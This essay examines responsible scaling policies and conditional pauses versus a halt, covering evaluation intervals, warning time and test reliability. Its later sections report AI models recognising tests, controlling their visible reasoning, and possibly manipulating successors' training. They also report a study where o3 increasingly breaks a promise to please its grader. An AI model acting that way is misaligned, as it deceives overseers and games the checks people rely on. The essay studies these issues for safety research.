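# Conditional AI pauses and responsible scaling policies: why pessimists reject them as substitutes for a halt

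## What a conditional pause is and how it differs from a halt

A conditional pause is an AI developer's commitment to stop training or releasing a model if a stated condition is met, usually that the model has a dangerous capability without matching safeguards. Twelve AI companies have published policies that base a model's required safeguards on its capabilities, and most have included such a commitment. These policies are called responsible scaling policies (RSPs) or frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" means the most capable AI at the time.

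A halt means stopping the development of more capable general AI now, without waiting for a test result. Its main advocates are pessimists about alignment, the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. They want a halt because they think current alignment methods would probably fail on much more capable AI, and they reject conditional pauses as a substitute.

### A rule and its parts

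Suppose a company tests a model halfway through training and finds that it could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The company's security is too weak to keep thieves from copying the model, so the company stops training and resumes only once it has improved its security enough.

The first published policy built on this idea came from Anthropic (2023), the maker of the Claude models. It sets thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the policy demands stronger safeguards or a pause. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), tiers of required safeguards loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Its own models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic defined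 a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would also reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, which Anthropic measured as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. A model counted even if it needed further tuning to do these things, as long as the tuning cost less than 1% of what the training cost, because someone who stole the model could tune it too.

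Anthropic promised to test its models every three months, and also each time effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so a better training method counts as additional compute. Because a model can cross a danger threshold between two tests, Anthropic designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin in effective compute. If danger begins at 6 units and the test triggers at 1, a test at 0.99 units finds nothing, but the next one comes at just under 4 units and triggers before the model reaches 6. This works only if someone can estimate the margin, and in October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques could not predict it with confidence, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

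Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have security strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and that even a state could steal them only at significant expense. Before anyone inside or outside the company could use the model, leading experts had to spend dozens of hours per topic trying, and failing, to get it to help them cause a catastrophe. Inadequate security would stop training, but if the experts succeeded, only the use of the model would stop.

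If a test triggered and the security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training and work out whether the alarm was real. If it was false, Anthropic would write new tests and continue training. If it was real, Anthropic could resume only after defining the next safety level and putting that level's security measures in place. If a model had already overshot the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them. The company also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

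The remaining part is the power to change the rule. Anthropic let its own board do this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the board's members. The company could also loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A provision like this, which lets a company relax its commitments when a rival does not match them, is an escape clause, and the next version of Anthropic's policy had a broader one. Anyone who can change the rule can also remove the pause from it, as Anthropic did in February 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

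### What the tests can show

A rule of this kind is only as reliable as its tests. *RSPs are pauses done right* (Evan Hubinger, 2023) distinguishes two kinds, and much of the later argument depends on the difference. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do a task if it tried, such as copying itself onto other computers and continuing to run. A safety evaluation tests whether, and when, a model would try to do something harmful, such as talking people out of shutting it down.

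Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, thought careful engineers could already make capability evaluations reliable with extra training that brings out what a model can do. But he knew of no reliable method for safety evaluations. This matters little while models are weak, because a model that could not seize power if it tried poses no takeover risk, whatever its goals. Once a model could seize power, the developer needs another reason to be confident that it is safe. One candidate is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is below a stated level.

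Hubinger wanted scaling policies to openly leave the required safety tests unspecified at this point. Researchers would add tests later, based on understanding a model's inner workings, and until they did, companies would have to stop short of models that might be capable of takeover. Anthropic also acknowledged in 2023 that it was generally not possible to give affirmative evidence of a model's safety. Defenders of conditional pauses and pessimists agree that this evidence is missing, but disagree about whether companies should keep advancing towards models that would require it.

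### Three things called a pause

If a model crosses Anthropic's threshold before the security work is finished, a conditional pause requires its developer to stop, whatever other companies are doing. A reciprocal pause requires the developer to stop only if its rivals also stop. Under a halt, nobody would have trained the model. Under pacing, which deliberately slows capability progress without stopping it, the model would have arrived later.

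The differences are easy to miss because people call all of these "pauses" and because real proposals mix them. An escape clause makes a conditional pause partly reciprocal. According to Williams and Freund, since February 2026 Anthropic has started from a lower level of protection and will add some stronger measures only if other companies do too or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define a halt as a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, lasting until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. They think this could take decades of research. They want governments to begin by building what they call an Off Switch: the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand, including the monitoring of specialised chips. The halt would follow when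 there is political will for it. This plan therefore also has a condition, but it is a political decision that governments can take without waiting for a laboratory result. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of carrying out a halt and the delay to AI's benefits among its drawbacks, and they concede that it is not a complete strategy.

### Origins in 2023

The public argument began with a proposal that had no capability threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The pause was meant to allow time to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit.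 More than 31,000 people signed the proposal.

This was a halt in form, though a very short one, because it would have started at once, without any test to trigger it, and could have ended on a set date. It was also narrow, leaving alone other AI research and products already on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The institute believed that the laboratories might like a pause but felt pressure to keep up with one another, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. It admitted that the work it hoped for would take longer than six months.

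The laboratories did not stop, but some adopted responsible scaling policies, an idea that came largely from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and is now called METR. Anthropic credited both when it published its policy on 19 September 2023, and ARC Evals described the general idea a week later. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a statement of which AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. ARC Evals thought a good policy also had to let outsiders check that the developer was following it, and prevent rushed or opaque changes to its text.

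ARC Evals hoped to appeal to two camps. People who wanted a moratorium would get a stop if dangerous capabilities appeared, and people who thought the worry premature would face no restriction until then. ARC Evals stressed that this argument depended on the evaluations being accurate enough. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that the commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy.

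In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have done so, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had not published one, including the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Williams and Freund note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the frameworks.

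In December 2025 METR found that nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI stated when they would hold back a release, but not when they would stop building. A commitment about release may cover most of the danger from misuse by customers, but it does little to address a central fear of the pessimists, that a model could cause a disaster while still inside the company.

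### What the pessimists believe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has stated the pessimists' premises most fully. MIRI is a Berkeley nonprofit that worked mainly on technical alignment research before turning towards policy in 2023. Its argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities.

MIRI holds that alignment methods are inadequate. Engineers train a modern AI by rewarding observable behaviour rather than designing its internal workings, and according to MIRI's *The Problem*, they have no way to put a particular goal into the system or verify that it is there. MIRI compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, yet it produced people who crave sugar and fat, tastes that tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to leave AI systems with similarly unreliable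 stand-ins for the goals developers wanted.

A first failure may also be irreversible. Most engineers learn by failing and trying again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued in TIME in March 2023 that nobody could learn from a mistake with a superhuman AI, because nobody would survive it. Practice on weaker models would help if they had the same problems, but MIRI expects many of the problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous.

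On this view, nobody can yet show that a powerful model is safe either. MIRI compares behavioural testing to judging whether a person would abuse great power by watching them hold power in a board game when they know you are watching. An AI with bad intentions and enough intelligence would behave well until it had a real opportunity. Hubinger identified the same gap in safety evaluations, but MIRI draws a harsher conclusion from it.

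MIRI's view is that even if a test works, developers can learn that a system is dangerous without learning how to make it safe, and a cautious company that stops does not prevent a careless one from continuing. MIRI therefore calls for a worldwide halt. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at over 90% without an aggressive policy response soon.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for a halt with Yudkowsky in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Connor Leahy, co-founder of the London AI company Conjecture, and campaign groups such as PauseAI have also called for a stop to the race towards superhuman AI, though their reasons differ from MIRI's on some points.

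The premises are not equally disputed. In a 2023 announcement that MIRI quotes, OpenAI wrote that it had no solution for steering a potentially superintelligent AI. Whether weaker systems can help is much more disputed. When Anthropic announced its policy, it argued that developers could use the strongest models from one safety level to help build the safety features of the next. MIRI considers such plans unsound because they rely on unaligned AI. Continued development under a conditional pause produces some of the knowledge that makes the next step safer if Anthropic is right, but mostly uses up time if MIRI is.

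### Why "substitute" is the disputed word

One can hold all of these premises and still think that a company with a scaling policy is better than one without. Yudkowsky took this attitude to the six-month letter. He wrote in TIME that its moratorium "would be better than no moratorium", but he refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium. Many critics of scaling policies similarly accept them as an addition to regulation but object when anyone offers them as a substitute for stopping.

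ARC Evals (now METR) faced this objection within a month. On 26 October 2023 it revised its description of RSPs because readers worried that it would seem to endorse conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if an immediate pause could be achieved globally and reliably. In the revised text, the organisation says it expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient and does not intend RSPs to replace regulation. A footnote adds that views on pauses varied within the organisation.

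Hubinger did argue that an RSP could, in a sense, substitute for a pause. He reasoned that people who want a pause presumably have a condition in mind for ending it, and can ask for that condition to be included in an RSP. If they have no such condition, they want a stop, which he considered unrealistic for the time being. But advocates of a halt do name conditions for ending it. Barnett and Scher ask for justified confidence in safety. A 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, with about 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in".

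Even with such a condition, an RSP would differ from a halt in what happens in the meantime. An RSP lets development continue until a test triggers a pause, while a halt stops development until someone has shown that continuing is safe. Under an RSP, training would therefore go on if the tests missed a danger or nobody knew how to test for it. AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)* lists among the standard objections that this shifts the burden of proof from the people building more capable systems to the people worried about them.

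At the highest capability levels, a conditional pause can amount to a halt. METR acknowledged that an RSP might commit a developer to pause indefinitely before building AI that could cause human extinction, and Hubinger thought the best route to a full stop was an RSP with requirements that nobody could meet. But a company might not impose such requirements on itself. A reviewer of Hubinger's post wrote in early 2025 that voluntary RSPs are not pauses done right, but that RSPs enforced through international regulation might roughly qualify. Hubinger replied that government regulation had always been the second step of his plan.

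## When the threshold triggers: the objection that it comes too late

A conditional pause protects people only if it starts before the model becomes dangerous. Pessimists doubt that it will, because companies test at intervals while capabilities keep rising, and because a model can do harm before it is released. Defenders answer that regular tests and a margin for error give enough warning as long as capabilities rise fairly smoothly. The amount of warning depends mainly on how fast AI is improving.

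### Intervals and buffers

Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months, to catch improvements made after the main training. It also included a sixfold buffer between the level that triggered a test and real danger.

A commenter on Hubinger's 2023 post asked why Anthropic had picked fourfold. The commenter said that if a laboratory had a half-trained model with three times the training computation of GPT-4, they would be very keen to know what it could do.

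Later versions were looser, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 the company kept the fourfold interval but extended the three-month interval to six months, because quarterly deadlines had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold, including informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results. Under the version that took effect in April 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and adds a discussion if it releases a significantly more capable model in between.

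Anthropic had a fair reason to drop a number it could not measure. But without the number, outsiders cannot work out how much warning the policy is supposed to give.

### The warning-time calculation

If effective compute grows g-fold a year, a k-fold rise takes ln k / ln g years. A fourfold rise takes twelve months at g = 4, six months at g = 16 and three months at g = 256.

A model may pass the trigger level the day after a test, so waiting for the next test can use up some of the buffer. The least warning a developer can count on is therefore the time a sixfold rise takes, minus the longest possible wait between tests. The table gives this figure for a three-month and a six-month interval, with an extra test whenever effective compute quadruples before the interval ends. The last column keeps the sixfold buffer, which Anthropic had dropped by then, to show the effect of the longer interval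 alone.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow fourfold | Time to grow sixfold | Least warning, three-month tests | Least warning, six-month tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 12.0 months | 15.5 months | 12.5 months | 9.5 months |
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 6.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 16-fold | 6.0 months | 7.8 months | 4.8 months | 1.8 months |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 1.9 months | 1.1 months |
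| 256-fold | 3.0 months | 3.9 months | 0.9 months | 0.9 months |

The rows for 9-fold and 81-fold growth come from an illustration in Anthropic's 2026 policy. If developers triple their computation in a year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute grows 9-fold. If AI then helps double the rate of progress, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, as much as it would otherwise grow in two. Doubling the rate halves the time the buffer lasts, but the wait for a test is still three months, so the minimum warning falls by more than half, from 6.8 months to 1.9.

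Nobody knows how long the safeguards would take to build, but Barnett and Scher allow decades for the research. Even writing down the requirements has been slow. An early 2025 review printed with *RSPs are pauses done right* noted that Anthropic had still not set requirements for ASL-4, about a year and a half after its first policy. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry have security that could probably withstand even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself promises to complete "moonshot" research projects on how to achieve that security. Even the 12.5 months in the table's slowest case is short compared with the time this kind of work may take.

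A short warning does not by itself defeat the rule, because a company that stops as soon as a test triggers can take as long as it likes over the safeguards while its model stays below the dangerous level. But the faster the field grows, the further a company falls behind by keeping its promise to stop. If the safeguards take three years, a rival that carries on at 4-fold annual growth will have multiplied its effective compute by 64 when the company resumes, and a rival at 9-fold growth will have multiplied it by 729.

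### How fast AI is improving

The public evidence for the value of g is patchy. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 1.9-fold a year. With computation tripling each year, g would be about 5.6, and a fourfold rise would take between nine and ten months. But the models were tiny and the tests fairly easy. The estimate also leaves out everything developers do after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

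In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published internal figures for the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were too urgent to wait.

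METR analysed the figures two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, compared 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A Swedish news summary, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

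A sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean that warning times have shrunk sevenfold. Over a short range, loss falls roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so if loss falls seven times as fast, the annual growth factor g is raised to the seventh power. If g had been 9 before, it would now be nearly five million, which is not believable. If OpenAI's pretraining had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, g would now be about 17, which is at least possible. This suggests that much of the apparent acceleration comes from a very slow start.

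Other evidence supports this. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. If it is right, the fast fall is a one-time catch-up and will slow down. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI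 used little test data.

Two indices that combine many tests of capability, one from the research group Epoch AI and one from METR, also show no matching speedup in early 2026, according to Techkoll. Three METR researchers have suggested that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, which can raise test scores while the loss barely changes. Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

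The finding does imply that one part of progress can change speed sharply within a single company, and that outsiders may hear of it late. The break came in February, and OpenAI published the figures in November. A buffer for pretraining based on the trend from 2022 to 2025 would have been too small. Closer access has not solved the problem either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public cannot check the value of g inside the leading companies, which is the one that matters most.

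### Danger before release

Even a test that triggers before release can come too late, because a model can cause harm as soon as its developer starts using it. Anthropic's 2026 policy warns that AI systems a company uses heavily in its own work could manipulate how it trains their successors and the evidence it uses to judge their safety. The company's Risk Reports therefore cover an internal model if Anthropic decides that it could pose significant new risks, and always if the model does large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic has 30 days after deciding that such a model needs covering to publish a discussion of it. The model is already in use by then, and at 81-fold annual growth, effective compute rises by about 40% in 30 days.

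A rule triggered by test results cannot prevent an accident that happens during the test. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports that OpenAI suffered a breach of its own infrastructure on 19 July 2026 during a set of evaluations called ExploitGym, and links to OpenAI's misalignment report on the incident.

Theft is harder still to undo. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without the company's filters, and a later pause in training does not recover the stolen copy. The thief can also keep improving the model. In 2024 Anthropic replaced its 1% allowance for extra tuning with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers. In 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the main danger at that level was many people getting access to a model without safeguards, and that a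 jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. That reasoning may be sound for weapons advice, but this level of security would not be enough for a model that is dangerous in the hands of a single government, and Anthropic asks for stronger security at that stage.

Developers also improve their models after the main training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. On a measure of capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. A company that scheduled its tests by pretraining alone could have missed the difference between the two models.

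Anthropic's calendar interval was a sensible answer to this, and the change from three months to six weakened it. It also covers only the improvements that the developer knows about. Another critic of Hubinger's post pointed out that testers would need methods for drawing out a model's abilities as good as anything that people invent later. For a model that is already public or stolen, the test has to anticipate years of other people's ingenuity. (Whether the tests measure the right thing even on the day is a separate dispute.)

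### Two assumptions behind scaling policies

In the discussion under Hubinger's post, one critic objected that RSPs rest on two assumptions and make them look legitimate. The first is that scaling below the threshold carries only a trivial risk of human extinction. The second is that models will remain safe for a substantial period after they start to trigger the tests.

Hubinger agreed that RSPs mostly assume the risk below the threshold is trivial, and he was happy to accept that assumption. He would have been very surprised if the next generation of models had posed a substantial risk of extinction. If they did, he thought there was already little chance of preventing it, because no government had anything close to the necessary rules. He preferred to plan further ahead, partly because companies give up future profits more readily than present ones.

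The critic shared the intuition that the current and next generations of AI models were unlikely to kill everyone, but did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1% for each tenfold increase in computation. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths, among people who do not know anyone is taking this risk with their lives.

The calculation depends on the 1% estimate. If someone could justify a risk of one in a million, the expected death toll would be 8,000. The calculation also leaves out any lives that AI might save, and a company that stopped alone would remove only its own share of the risk. But better tests would not answer the objection, because it concerns scaling that happens before any test triggers. The critic is asking for a reason to believe that the risk is very small. Earlier models did no great harm, but that is weak evidence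 about a model ten times the size.

Hubinger found the assumption of a safe period after the trigger trickier. In principle, he said, a developer can set the threshold at any level of capability, so some level should be both detectable and safe even though scaling beyond it is not. The difficulty is identifying that level in advance. He and the critic disagreed less than it may seem. The critic accepted that the conditions for ending a moratorium might well look like an RSP, but wanted the moratorium to last until countries around the world had RSPs they could accept.

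### When Hubinger's replies hold

Hubinger had several answers to the worry about timing, and they depend on growth in different ways.

Hubinger expected most dangerous capabilities to be highly correlated, so that a test of almost any of them would serve as a warning for the rest. In *RSPs are pauses done right* he added that developers could check the correlation directly and change course if it was weak. Such a test works best when progress comes from general improvements such as larger training runs, which tend to raise all capabilities together, and less well when developers use reinforcement learning to build particular skills. Even broad measures can diverge. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat. In early 2026 the loss began to improve faster, but the index did not. A developer who watched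 only one of them would have missed a change in the other. Hubinger also conceded that dangerous capabilities that rise together could all arrive at once.

He thought the most important step was to keep testing the next model during training. When a reader asked whether this would be too slow or expensive, he pointed to Anthropic's schedule. Testing during training works if the company can finish a test and act on the result before the model crosses the buffer. At 4-fold growth this is easy. At 16-fold growth, testing every six months leaves less than two months of warning, and Anthropic had already found quarterly tests too frequent to do thoroughly. At 256-fold growth, a thorough test could take up most of the buffer.

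His other proposal, a strict limit on how far a company may scale beyond the last model it has fully tested, handles fast growth much better. Suppose the limit is fourfold and the buffer is sixfold. The company has to wait for the test results before it scales further, however long they take, so the yearly growth rate no longer matters. In practice this would be a series of short pauses that happen whether or not there is any sign of danger, which is closer to what the pessimists want. The proposal would require a measure of effective compute that included better algorithms and improvements after training, and a buffer whose size could be justified. Anthropic gave up on specifying such a buffer in 2024.

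All of these replies depend on AI progress being somewhat continuous. Hubinger thought it needed to be only slightly continuous for the approach to work. He thought extremely abrupt progress might cause problems but considered it unlikely.

The record so far mostly shows trends becoming steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis of METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, estimates that this length is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by about twofold, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, perhaps both because of large-scale reinforcement learning. On this reading,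 the industry has not doubled its speed twice. A careful developer could allow in advance for a twofold speed-up, which halves the time a buffer lasts.

Jumps are more dangerous than steeper trends, because a model can pass the whole buffer between one test and the next. dprkay redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's progress and found that it fitted quite well with a substantial jump at the company's Mythos model, followed by a trend about 1.6 times as steep as before. That is one person's reading of a graph with few points, but the catch-up that gw proposes for OpenAI would also be a jump. If a year of research makes training three times as efficient, as in Anthropic's illustration, applying two years of saved-up research at once would raise effective compute ninefold, more than the old sixfold buffer. At the slower rate that Patel and Han measured, the rise would be about 3.5-fold, which is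 within the buffer. So the most reassuring explanation of METR's finding, that the acceleration will not last, is also the hardest to reconcile with the assumption of smooth progress.

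## Measuring danger: why pessimists distrust the evaluations

Even a test that runs in time can miss a danger. Pessimists expect this because testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, overlook whole kinds of danger, or mistake what is easy to measure for what matters. They also expect capable models to behave differently when they recognise a test. Companies also have a financial reason to interpret unclear results as evidence of safety.

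### Bringing out what a model can do

When a model fails a task, either it cannot do the task or the testers have not found the prompt, tools or training that would let it succeed. Testers call the search for these "elicitation". A test result is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, and better elicitation may later produce a higher result.

Hubinger's answer was to fine-tune the model, briefly training it further on the task itself, which should usually bring out skills it mostly has already. This works best for tasks that a computer can score quickly, such as breaking into a practice network. It is harder in biology, where testers may need weeks in a laboratory to learn whether the model's advice works.

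Companies now treat elicitation as a routine part of testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, covers it separately for cybersecurity and for harmful manipulation. Developers can also add a safety buffer to allow for what testers miss. To estimate how large it should be, they could retest old models with new methods and see how much the scores rise. Ordinary engineering can answer much of this objection, as long as the developer knows which ability to look for.

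### Dangers nobody thought of

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes an ability that nobody had looked for. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. The CoTControl benchmark measures how well a model can control what it writes there. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on it than any model current in October 2026, but nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark did not exist yet. Cheng does not report any harm from this, but a developer that relies on reading the reasoning would want to know about such an ability in advance.

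A commenter on Hubinger's 2023 post had asked for protection against surprises of this kind. The commenter thought a company needed tests for every problem anyone had thought of, as well as strong evidence that no other problem could cause a catastrophe. Finding no other problems with current methods would not be enough. If the company could not estimate the risk from unknown problems, the commenter wanted it to pause until it could.

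No engineer can give that assurance about an aircraft either. The industry can manage this uncertainty because investigators learn from each crash, but MIRI's premise is that nobody would survive to learn from a first failure with superhuman AI. The demand is therefore excessive for a model that could at worst cause a serious but survivable accident, and much more reasonable for one that might be able to take over.

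Hubinger agreed that tests for known problems were not enough, so he put his hopes in understanding-based evaluations, in which a developer has to prove that it understands a model's inner workings well enough to notice a problem that every other test would miss. He wanted policies to leave room for these evaluations to be added later. Nobody yet had a measure of understanding that was hard to game, and he argued that companies that wrote the requirement immediately would write one that was easy to game.

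The commenter thought that waiting to define a safety standard would give companies the wrong incentive, because a company could then choose the strictest standard it could meet, whether or not that standard was sufficient. The commenter preferred very conservative limits from the start, which a company could relax only after outsiders had reviewed a compelling argument. A company could also tie its decisions to the judgement of a known sceptic such as Yudkowsky, though the commenter doubted that most laboratories would agree to that. Another risk was that researchers would produce a test they wrongly trusted before they produced one that worked.

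An explicit gap protects people only if companies stop when they reach it, as Hubinger intended. Nobody has filled the gap since, and Anthropic no longer acknowledges it. Williams and Freund note that the company's 2026 rewrite dropped all references to the unfinished ASL-4 standards. In November 2026, Cheng pointed out that Anthropic's public safety roadmap contained no goal for alignment.

### Exact numbers for the wrong quantity

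Another commenter feared that researchers would fill the gap too soon, and compared AI safety to neuroscience. Neuroscientists can reliably measure reaction times and the brain's electrical activity, so they measure both while changing the number of green blocks on a screen, and present the relationship as a finding about attention. The commenter wrote that many of them privately admit they have no idea what attention is. In AI safety, the commenter feared, people would demand concrete tests and researchers would supply the ones they knew how to build. The many results would then convince everyone, including the researchers, that they understood more than they did.

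Hubinger replied that his proposal already dealt with this. Companies would rely on tests where the tests worked, which for him meant capability evaluations, and would openly admit where the tests failed. He also thought it unfair to criticise his plan for assuming that an unsolved problem would be solved, since every plan for success had to do that. Another reader answered that hidden assumptions deserve criticism, and that asking critics for a better plan makes useful criticism harder to find.

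The critics wanted different things. One called the existing policies vague and asked for numerical triggers, such as stopping when a model scored above 20 on one deception test and resuming only when it scored below 10 on another. Nobody had a deception test that could justify such numbers, so this demand was an example of what the neuroscience commenter feared. When a defender of RSPs objected that writing a policy this specific was a hard open problem, the critic agreed and concluded that companies should tell governments so plainly instead of promoting the policies.

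Biological weapons have since provided the best-documented case, and it involves capability evaluations, the kind Hubinger considered workable. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of RSPs and later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. His example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) was a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, allowing many more people to make them. Testers cannot directly count how many more people could do so. According to *Smokey this is not nam or already over the red line*, an essay on AI thresholds, many biological tests exist, but the public ones tend to use substitute tasks, and none shows when models began to help novices in practice.

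Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that, in internal tests, the model had been better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. The company turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. According to Karnofsky (2026) in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, more than nine months later, after extensive work, including a well-funded randomised controlled trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

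Karnofsky calls this wide band of uncertainty a "grey zone". He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would reach early enough for serious risk to be prevented, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. In May 2026 Anthropic again revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, to more closely match the danger it had in mind.

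So testers can score a model accurately and still not know how much danger it adds. This supports the warning about false precision and weakens Hubinger's hope that capability evaluations would be enough for the early stages of the plan. But Anthropic added the protections because it could not rule the danger out, which is how pessimists want companies to treat uncertainty at every level.

### Models that recognise a test

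All of these tests are less informative if a model behaves differently during them. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, lists four recent models that speculated in their written reasoning about being in a test: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning went on, o3 and its newer models reasoned more about whether they were being tested. The company acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests.

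A model may notice that it is being tested and still behave as it would have otherwise. To find out whether a model's beliefs affect its behaviour, researchers have to change those beliefs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

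The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied how models respond to their grader, the automated process that scores their answers during training. They made two copies of each model version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no such description to imitate. The team then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

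| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

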